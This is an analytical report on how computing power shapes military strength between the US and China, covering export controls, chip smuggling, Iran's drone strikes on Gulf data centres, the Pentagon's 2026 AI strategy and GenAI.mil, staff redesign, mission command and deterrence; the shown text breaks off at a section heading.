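Suppose Blue has seven units of compute and Red has one. Each has 0.1 of a unit ready in secure military facilities. Red can bring another 0.6 online after five days, and Blue another 3 after 60 days. The table shows how much work each has done, in units multiplied by days.

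| Day | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 18 |
| 60 | 6 | 39 |
| 74 | 49 | 49 |
| 90 | 99 | 60 |

Blue catches up with Red on day 74. In a war that lasts a month, Red would have done six times as much work as Blue with a seventh of Blue's compute. If Blue cut its delay to 15 days, it would overtake Red on about day 18.

The United States has done some of this mobilising in advance. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and Claude was already running on classified systems before the war with Iran. Ordinary staff work may not need much more, since by the earlier estimate a single site like Omaha could complete millions of tasks a day. The delay matters more for work that could use a large part of the country's computing power, such as an emergency search for flaws in all the software its armed forces depend on. A government could measure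 its own delay by holding drills, as it does for calling up reservists.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls slow the growth of China's compute but can't reduce what it already has, because an installed chip keeps working for years.

The policy has changed direction several times. As *The LLM Mirage* recounts, the Commerce Department issued rules in January 2025 that divided the world into tiers and limited how much compute many countries could import. Within four months, the department said it would withdraw them. In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

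Those sales could matter more than Huawei's chip production this decade. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate.

Smuggling is the other large gap. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China had. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The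 difference suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices can classify the same shipment differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, points to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It says some of the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Smuggling shows that buyers can evade the controls, but also that the controls constrain China, since Chinese buyers would not pay smugglers for chips they could order openly. On Epoch's middle estimate, stopping all smuggling would have cut China's compute by about a third. A generous policy on H200 sales could add more compute than that.

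### Rented computing

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally avoid the export controls by renting chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that US rules set no limit on remote use of even the most advanced chips. Nobody outside the cloud companies knew how much China was renting.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Its effect will depend on whether data-centre owners can tell who their customers are, because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller.

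An American supplier could cut off China's access to rented chips within minutes of a war starting, so Chinese officers would be foolish to rely on them in war plans. But a company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished model to China and keep it. The rule therefore does more to slow the development of Chinese models than to reduce the computing power that China's military could use in a war. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips.

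Washington may not enforce the controls strictly. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said US policy could turn toward either making deals with China or robust enforcement, but judged a middle path more likely than either.

### Electricity, water and cyberattack

An enemy can stop a data centre without damaging its chips. *AI Sovereignty*, by Clancy and Naugle, models a country's AI capacity as dependent on chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, each of which takes a different length of time to build up. A shortage of any one can leave the others idle. An attacker would therefore do best to destroy whatever is both scarce and slow to replace.

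A data centre's weak point in the United States might well be its large electrical transformers, which factories build to order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five. Backup generators can keep a site running through a short blackout, and some sites have their own gas turbines, but the largest planned data centres need gigawatts, which are hard to generate on site. Cooling is another weakness. The densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, and a site that cools itself by evaporating water would have to slow down or stop if its water supply failed.

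A cyberattack on the software that manages a data centre could have the same effect, perhaps only for a few hours and without revealing the attacker. Spreading computers over many places gives little protection if they all run the same software, because one flaw may let an attacker into every site. Clancy and Naugle also mention a slower method: a foreign government could amplify local anger at new data centres, power lines and waterworks. That would be hard to distinguish from the genuine opposition already growing in several US states.

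### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The attack started fires and knocked out banking apps across a region of 50 million people, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). *AI Sovereignty* adds that debris from a downed drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain.

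Iran then published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. It also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction for OpenAI and its partners. Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 21 July. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that satellite images show extensive damage there. CNN dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, while other accounts put it in March. By early August the two sides had attacked at least five data centres, including one in Iran that US forces hit. In mid-September Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline, more than six months after the first attack.

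Iran said it hit the Bahrain site because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon holds Pentagon contracts, and Responsible Statecraft notes that Claude, which US forces used to identify targets, runs on Amazon's cloud. That connects the company to the war, but it doesn't show that these buildings did any military work. Iran also had an economic motive. It had been attacking refineries and tourist sites in the same countries, and the Gulf states were investing more heavily in AI than in any other industry.

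No public evidence suggests that the attacks slowed American targeting. If Iran meant to reduce US military computing, it probably failed, but it did considerable harm to banks and to the Gulf's plans to sell computing to the world.

#### Hardening, dispersal and repair

The attacks suggest that ordinary data centres are difficult to harden. Philip Wray, an insurer, told CNN that they are effectively giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to protect them against bombs and drones. A thicker roof might stop a small drone, but the cooling towers, generators and transformers usually stand outside. This outdoor equipment is also easy to find. Epoch uses satellite pictures of cooling-tower fans to help judge which buildings at Horinger are running, and an enemy could do the same.

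Dispersal protects data better than it protects computing power. A bank that keeps copies of its records at three sites loses no records if one site burns down, but it does lose that site's computing power and can replace it only with spare capacity elsewhere. Suppose three equal sites each run at 60 per cent of capacity. If one is lost, the other two can take over its work by running at 90 per cent. If two are lost, as in the UAE on 1 March, the third can do only 56 per cent of the original work, even at full capacity. The owner could keep more chips in reserve, but they would earn no revenue while idle.

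A military may cope better than a bank with losing chips, because a government can give its own work priority on those that survive. Military computing is also easier to disperse if it mostly runs models that are already trained, since computers in different cities can handle thousands of separate questions. Training a leading model usually requires tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them, so a single hit could halt the whole run.

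The six months offline probably overstate how long repairs take, because the war also disrupted the UAE's ports and made skilled workers harder to attract. Amazon also had good reason not to install new chips where missiles could hit them, as the second attack on Bahrain showed. A government that urgently needed the computing might accept that risk and repair a site much faster.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about well-defended sites in an enemy's home territory. Amazon's buildings were within a few hundred kilometres of Iran. The UAE has modern air defences, but they also had to protect airports, ports and refineries. Colossus 2 is more than 10,000 kilometres from Iran, and Horinger is hundreds of kilometres from the Chinese coast. To hit either, an enemy would need long-range missiles, bombers or people already inside the country. Ukraine showed that the last is possible in June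 2025, when it launched drones from lorries inside Russia and damaged bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. But an attack on the American or Chinese mainland could bring nuclear retaliation, so a government would weigh it very differently from a strike on a warehouse in Bahrain.

A war around Taiwan would stop the supply of most new advanced chips, which could deny compute to both China and the United States. Chips already installed would keep working. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a semiconductor supply shock.

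### How a lead in compute erodes

A lead in compute is worth less if a rival can get similar results with fewer chips. The easiest way is to download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. Dotterrer estimated that the best of these were only three months behind the leading models.

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek describes training one copy of a medium-sized model by trial and error and another on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. The first copy solved 47 per cent of a set of hard competition mathematics problems and the second 73 per cent. The second copy could learn from solutions that R1 had already found.

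In that case DeepSeek was copying its own model. To copy a rival's model, a company has to buy or steal access to it, and the rival can close suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers stay close to the leader more than it helps them overtake it.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute could match the rival's current best model in about 23 months. The rival would have a better model by then, but for some purposes that doesn't matter, because a missile that can already recognise a destroyer gains little from further improvement.

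Many weapons, such as Ukraine's guided drones, never needed a large model. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun, made for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Building a working weapon would take much more than a dataset, and the dataset doesn't show how the software would cope with smoke or decoys. But a developer could train such a model on a handful of chips, so export controls aimed at the largest data centres would not prevent it.

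Defenders of the controls reply that running models at scale still takes compute. If China and the United States had the same open-weight model, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies, which would let it read more intercepts, test more software for flaws and try more designs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a country can't stockpile AI capabilities, so it needs the chips, power and access every day.

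The reply is convincing for work that is never finished. If the trend in the cyber results from Britain's AI Security Institute held, using seven times as many tokens on each attempt would raise the chance of success by about 15 percentage points, which is a real but not overwhelming advantage. It is weak where a force needs only a limited amount of work, such as guiding the last kilometre of a drone's flight, because China can guide a very large number of drones without matching American data centres.

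### China's response to scarce chips

Chinese military writers expect what they call *intelligentized* warfare, in which weapons, planning and command all use AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said such warfare was on the horizon. Some writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) compare superiority in machine intelligence to command of the air, and expect the side that understands and decides faster to paralyse the other's command system. This ambition resembles the American theory of agentic warfare, but the PLA has to pursue it with far fewer advanced chips.

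The PLA's purchases suggest that much of its AI work needs little central computing. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020. About a third were for autonomous vehicles, the largest category. *Silicon Twist* (2022), also from the centre, identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. These numbers are tiny compared with a data centre of 81,000 chips, so smugglers could supply them even if the controls stopped most large shipments. Both studies are several years old and rely on public records, which leave out secret programmes.

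Later reporting shows a shift towards Chinese models and chips. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that more contractors were promising to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's. Some PLA institutions still wanted Nvidia chips. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Nobody outside the university has shown that the assessments were good, but the claim illustrates why an open-weight model appeals to an army that can't buy enough chips to train one itself.

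The Chinese state also tries to use its civilian computing more efficiently. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes the national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project, which links data centres across the country and sends work from the crowded coast to the interior, where land and power are cheaper. Horinger belongs to one of its clusters. In 2023 China had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres. A state that already directs where computing goes might mobilise it faster than one that must negotiate with five companies, as Red does in the example. But a network of many sites with different kinds of chip is poorly suited to training one very large model, and central direction doesn't by itself make old chips useful.

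### Allies and middle powers

Most countries have too little compute to compete with either power. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI clusters.

These countries can rent computing from abroad, which is quick but leaves their armed forces dependent on a supplier that might cut them off or put its own customers first in a crisis. They can also persuade American companies to build data centres on their territory. The host government could then inspect, tax and regulate the site, and would find it easier to claim a share of the computing in an emergency, but it still wouldn't control the supply of chips or the models, which need regular updates from their makers. Finally,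 they can build their own data centres, as the European Union plans to do with publicly supported "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. In December 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about that many, while the European Commission was still preparing to invite formal proposals.

The Carnegie paper proposes a *compute coalition*, a loose network of democracies that would build data centres in one another's countries and divide up the rest of the supply chain. Japan and the Netherlands make chipmaking machines, Taiwan and South Korea make chips, and Canada and northern Europe have spare electricity. The United States, its major allies and India would together generate considerably more electricity than China. The paper advises governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of offering subsidies. In its financial model of a 100-megawatt American data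 centre, a year's delay costs about $550 million, which is more than the added cost if electricity prices doubled.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

There are good reasons to spread compute among allies, since America's grid is short of capacity and a wider network has no single point of failure. The argument is weakest where it assumes that these allies can rely on Washington. A country deciding whether to spend billions on American chips has seen the United States issue worldwide limits on them and then drop those limits within four months.

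Hosting American compute can also make a country a target. The United States required the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to phase out Huawei's equipment before it would approve their chip imports. Iran later listed G42 as a target. By one estimate, the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million after the war began.

The Carnegie model ranks countries by what a data centre would earn there. Before allowing for the war, it ranks the UAE first, followed by the United States and Finland. In its scenario of a prolonged war, the UAE falls to sixth. The model doesn't account for Finland's long border with Russia, so a coalition that wanted its computing to survive a war might do better to put more of it in Canada, which ranks fourth.

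## Staffs, budgets and force structure

A government with enough chips still has to decide how to structure its armed forces once machine work is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute paid about $10 for a 50-million-token attempt. At that rate, a million-token staff task would cost roughly 20 cents. An officer who finishes five such tasks a day completes about 1,250 a year and might cost the government $200,000 over that time. A machine could do the same work for $250, or for $25,000 if checking its output and connecting it to the right data made each task a hundred times more expensive.

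### What cheap machine work would change

Headquarters are the obvious place to cut. A staff of 300 has 44,850 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a staff of 100 has 4,950, so a smaller staff should spend less of its day coordinating. A smaller headquarters is also harder to find. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) includes an image of a US brigade's electronic emissions during training in California, in which the command posts appear bright red. An enemy could use such an image to target them with missiles.

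Headquarters have grown even as computers made reports easier to write. Automating staff work may not shrink them if a commander who used to ask for three plans now asks for thirty. Junior officers learn their trade by doing routine staff work, so an army that gives all of it to machines will need another way to train its future chiefs of staff.

A force would also buy fewer crewed vehicles and more expendable machines. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). That is a large order by American standards, but Ukraine, which uses about 9,000 drones a day, would go through it in less than a week.

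More drones require more technicians to repair the radios, retrain the vision models and change the software when the enemy starts jamming a new frequency. To illustrate why they are hard to hire, ARI, an advocacy group, describes a hypothetical data-science graduate who wants to serve the country but has a $145,000 offer from a mid-tier technology firm.

Faster analysis can also leave other resources as the bottleneck. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites an intelligence official who said that image models raised the number of targets the US military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran. If the official's figure is right, they could process nearly fifteen times as many targets as they hit, and spending more on targeting software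 would have helped far less than spending on munitions or better checks.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 is the main American attempt to reorganise around AI. He ordered the Department of War to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months.

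The strategy assumes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". Officials must measure how quickly they deploy software, and the newest models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in law. An office that refuses to share data with the Pentagon's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

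Hegseth also promised "substantial resources" for computing, from data centres to edge devices, but gave no figure. The plan relies heavily on private companies, which are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

There is a strong case for updating models quickly where they are improving fast. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a month-old model could handle tasks about 86 per cent as long as the newest model could, and a year-old model only 17 per cent as long. But a new model does not help a supply clerk if the old one already fills in the clerk's forms correctly. And a unit that needs two weeks to test each model and gets a new one every month spends about half its time testing.

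### Results by late 2026

The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025, and the strategy made it one of the seven projects a month later.

| Date in 2026 | Reported use of GenAI.mil | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1.2 million people had used it | Pentagon official |
| Mid-June | 1.5 million daily users | News report |
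| Late June | 1.6 million people had used it | Pentagon's AI office |
| 22 September | 1.7 million people had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Pentagon official |
| 24 September | More than 2 million users in one week | Pentagon official, in a news report |

The reported user figures for GenAI.mil can't all be right. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives a June claim of 1.5 million daily users, but that is probably the number of people who had ever used the site. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than the total that another official had given two days earlier. That official may have used an old number, or the two may have counted users differently. The more useful figure is the half-million near-daily users in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power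 users'* (Harper, 2026), which is about a sixth of the Pentagon's three million personnel. Before Trump's second term, roughly 80,000 people there used generative AI at all.

The average user seems to have done much less. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2026), counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. Even 90 million would average about two a week for each of the 1.6 million users. At 5,000 tokens per prompt, the Omaha data centre described earlier could have processed all 90 million in about an hour and a half.

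Agents could use far more computing power. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that staff had built 100,000 agents within weeks of getting the tool, and by June the AI office counted "hundreds of thousands". Nobody has published how many are still in use. If 100,000 agents each did ten tasks a day, at a million tokens per task, they would need about an eighth of the Omaha site's capacity. One such agent for each of the three million personnel would need four sites that size. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that "we don't have the capacity" and that the department should choose models of the right size for each job.

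The 30-day target looks harder to meet. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Later updates may be faster because the connection now exists. But in late September, officials still described the spread of leading models to secret and top-secret networks as a future step.

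Less is known about the other projects. The table draws mainly on Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, a survey from August.

| Project | Aim | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find new ways to fight with and against AI | Four drones attacked inflatable tanks in Florida in January, and officials chose 25 companies for a June trial |
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and planning | Announced in June with three regional commands as first users |
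| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations | Aim only |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | A Navy hackathon in June |
| Project Grant | More active deterrence | Aim only |
| GenAI.mil | AI models for all staff | About 500,000 near-daily users |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building office agents | The same hackathon |

Some results may be secret, and the strategy has classified annexes. Among the projects with public results, the clearest success is the one that required the least organisational change, because employees can use a chatbot without changes to units, budgets or the chain of command. In November the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that its programmes continue as before.

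Hegseth's strategy makes future funding depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. Usage is much easier to count than mission impact, but a unit that builds fifty agents and abandons them will score higher on usage than one that uses a single agent every day to find faulty helicopter parts.

### Where the money goes

US defence spending came to roughly $1 trillion in 2026, and Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion in 2027. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first with a separate section for autonomy, which came to $13.4 billion, or a little over 1 per cent of the total. Most of that, about $9.4 billion, was for uncrewed aircraft, and $1.2 billion was for software to make different systems work together.

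A growing budget also lets the Pentagon avoid the hardest choices by adding drones without retiring anything. When the services try to retire equipment, Congress often objects. Steckler recounts that the Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on a drone better suited to jamming. Appropriations committees repeatedly refused because the replacement plans did not satisfy them. Members of both parties also fought to keep building the Navy's troubled Littoral Combat Ship, which supported thousands of jobs.

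More spending on computing can make it harder to build more machines. A company that builds uncrewed ships told Steckler that it competes with data-centre builders for Caterpillar engines, which are used in both ships and backup generators.

A small programme can still move quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to make LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. It is unclear whether such a small company could make tens of thousands of the drones.

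### Redesigning the staff

Most armies still organise their staffs much as Napoleon's did, with separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and supply. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (CSIS, 2025), Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer propose replacing this structure. They argue that it is too slow, and that China plans to attack large central headquarters with missiles, jamming and cyber operations.

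Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three smaller staffs that combine officers with AI agents. The Networked Staff spreads the work across linked groups instead of passing it up and down a hierarchy. The Relational Staff organises the work around exchanges between people and agents. In the Adaptive Staff, people and agents continuously revise the plan using doctrine, history and live data. The commander gets a changing set of options instead of a single plan.

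The researchers tested these designs in war games based on three ways China might attack Taiwan: a blockade, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and a landing. The Adaptive Staff did best in all three. This makes sense because a plan for a blockade can go out of date within hours if one convoy gets through. But the researchers tested their own designs, in simulations where the data arrive and the agents keep running. An Adaptive Staff depends on a constant flow of information, which the researchers expect China to attack.

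Jensen acknowledges some of this in an article for The Conversation (2025), which calls for stress tests under cyberattack and jamming, and for a dramatic change in officers' education so that they learn to build agents as well as use them. Military Strategy Magazine questions two assumptions behind agentic staffs: that language models are suited to planning whole campaigns, and that they can handle the art of war as well as its science. An agent can calculate how many lorries a landing needs, but it is less clear that it can judge whether the landing is a good idea.

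### Who should decide

AI could push decisions up or down the chain of command. A general whose software analyzes every drone's video may want to direct each platoon, while a platoon with its own AI agents may no longer need much help from the general. Burdette and colleagues argue in their RAND report that neither extreme makes the best use of AI, because headquarters and forward units each know things the other doesn't. For example, a platoon may see that a bridge has collapsed, while its headquarters may know that another brigade needs the only other crossing that night.

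RAND favours *mission command*, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. A simple model shows why faster headquarters don't remove the need for it. Suppose local conditions change about once an hour, and an order is right only if nothing has changed since headquarters got its information. The chance that nothing has changed after *d* minutes is *e*^(−*d*/60), which is 72 per cent for a 20-minute delay and 97 per cent for a 2-minute delay. Suppose also that jamming cuts the link half the time, and that a unit deciding by itself is right 80 per cent of the time.

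| Arrangement | Good decisions |
|---|---|
| Headquarters takes 20 minutes, and units wait for orders | 36% |
| Headquarters takes 2 minutes, and units wait for orders | 48% |
| Headquarters takes 20 minutes, and units act alone when cut off | 76% |
| Units always decide alone | 80% |
| Headquarters takes 2 minutes, and units act alone when cut off | 88% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is useful. A slow headquarters makes things worse, even with a backup, because its orders are often out of date. AI makes the headquarters' orders worth following, but only if units can still act without them. An army that stopped training junior leaders because it had a fast new headquarters would fall from 88 per cent to 48 per cent. If the link never failed, the army could get 97 per cent from headquarters alone, so the case for mission command depends heavily on how much jamming a force expects.

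### Why armies adopt technology slowly

Michael Horowitz, who coined "precise mass", argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organisational change, so only a few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost little but required a group to change how it recruited and fought, and several older militant groups never adopted it. Horowitz expects organisations to adapt more easily if they are young, experiment a lot and define their purpose broadly.

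The theory fits the American results fairly well. Chatbots for office work, which cost each unit little and require little reorganisation, spread within months. An agentic staff is also cheap, but it would abolish some officers' jobs and change how the rest earn promotion. Replacing most crewed squadrons with robotic aircraft would be expensive and disruptive. If Horowitz is right, a newer organisation such as Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, created in 2024, may benefit more from modest computing power than an older organisation does from far more.

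Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics a force uses, explains victory better than technology or numbers. Since 1918, he says, successful armies have survived modern firepower by dispersing, using cover, combining different weapons and letting small units manoeuvre independently. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but a deep, well-hidden defence stopped them. In 1991 American tanks destroyed Iraqi units at the battle of 73 Easting with very few losses. Biddle used simulations to argue that such low losses required both better American technology and Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions.

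In Ukraine, troops survive by dispersing and hiding, as Biddle would expect. But small drones now cause most of the damage to Russian equipment, and because they can fly into a trench or a garage, they have changed what counts as cover. Technology seems to matter more than Biddle's theory allows, though tactics still determine how much damage it does to each side.

Richard Danzig emphasizes assimilation, an institution's ability to absorb what it acquires. His image of a feast and a wired jaw suggests that buying more compute could widen the gap between what a military owns and what it can use.

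#### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight barriers that slow the US military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as the main example. The table's last column is a judgment about how much AI agents could help.

| Barrier | Example | Could agents ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Leading object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on drone-sized hardware | Partly, by designing better small models |
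| Culture | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Very little |
| Bureaucracy | One office managed the Switchblade drone's aircraft and another its munition | Yes for paperwork, no for divided authority |
| Politics | Congress protects old equipment and the jobs that go with it | Very little |
| Industry | American drones need alternatives to Chinese batteries and motors | Partly, by improving designs |
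| Testing | It takes 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft | Partly, through simulation |
| Integration | Doctrine, training and supply must change together | Partly, by connecting software |
| Oversight | People must remain accountable for the use of force | No, and Steckler wants to keep this one |

The Army's pairing of drones with helicopters shows how culture can waste a good idea. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apache helicopters and kept revising how they worked together. Its commander told Steckler that success rates rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The Army later made the pairing a standard programme, using an ageing drone called the Shadow and putting the helicopter pilots in charge. Some units began deploying without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation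 battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. A force can therefore resist a new technology and then, after adopting it, refuse to admit that it isn't working.

The Biden administration's Replicator programme was more urgent. It was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Two officials blamed bureaucracy. Because the money came from the services' existing budgets, the services insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft.

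The Pentagon has since merged the offices that buy related weapons and abolished its slow process for approving requirements. Companies also used that process to learn what the military needed, so removing it could leave them unsure. The department also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon official, told the meeting covered by DefenseScoop that "we lost some really, really good people". He presented GenAI.mil as part of the answer, but the Pentagon cut staff before showing that AI could do their work.

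Steckler expects a major war to lower most of these barriers, since an army that is losing ground will try almost anything. Even Ukraine's leaders resisted small attack drones until pressure from the front changed their minds. But factories still take time to build, and a country that waits until war breaks out to reorganise may not finish soon enough.

### Could agents clear the way themselves?

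Horowitz's and Biddle's theories draw on the history of earlier technologies, which could not assist in their own adoption. AI agents can, for example by writing training manuals, so that history may make the obstacles to adopting them seem harder to overcome than they are.

Data are probably the best example. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project called the service's data scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy official said that the fleet captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. Agents can't label data that a ship never saved, but they can label old records and write software that connects two databases. In the Minab case, such a link might have carried the analyst's 2019 note about the school into the main targeting files. Agents can also draft contracts, run simulated tests and teach a mechanic to repair an unfamiliar drone.

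Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, proposes fitting AI agents into the existing military structure as commanders' subordinates. Units would test them on real tasks and give them aims they can pursue when cut off. This would be easier for an army than inventing a new kind of staff, because officers already know how to command. They would also have to learn the agents' strange weaknesses. Nichols notes that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved.

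AI agents will help least where the obstacle is a person with the authority to refuse, such as a general who won't give up a squadron. An agent can write a budget request in a minute, but a committee still has to approve it, and the committee may become slower if every office sends ten times as many requests.

Rivals can also use agents to remove their obstacles. If good agents make every army better at adopting AI, military advantage will depend less on organisational skill and more on computing power and industry. Slow organisations with plenty of compute, such as the Pentagon, would then have the most to gain.

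## Deterrence and the incentive to strike first

Most governments would rather prevent a war than win one. They try to prevent wars partly through *deterrence*, which means persuading a rival that attacking would be a mistake. For deterrence to work, the rival has to see what the other side can do, believe that it would do it, and expect to lose by attacking. Nuclear missiles meet these conditions fairly well. Rivals can count silos in satellite images, governments hold public exercises, and everyone knows what a warhead would do to a city.

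### What a rival can see

AI is much harder to see. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site partly from satellite pictures, but satellites can't show whether a data centre's chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to look for flaws in an air-defence network. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to observe discoveries made inside a small data centre. They point out that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before anyone described it in public. A better model or algorithm is just as easy to hide. Delegated authority is too, because a drone that needs human approval before attacking looks the same as one that doesn't.

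Showing a capability can also destroy it. If a government proves that it can shut down a rival's radar through a software flaw, the rival will fix the flaw. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it has a weapon that deters nobody, and the rival may start a war it would have avoided had it known.

Governments can also overestimate each other. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overrate them for fear of investing too little, which encourages their rivals to do the same. They also describe an autonomous weapon guarding a border that might mistake warning shots, which a human guard would probably understand, for an attack and fire back.

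A rival may doubt that a president would order a nuclear strike, so delegating the launch to a machine can make the threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. However, the rival has to know about the machine, and the machine must never launch by mistake. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*), but other governments have no easy way to check.

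### Why a weakening state might attack

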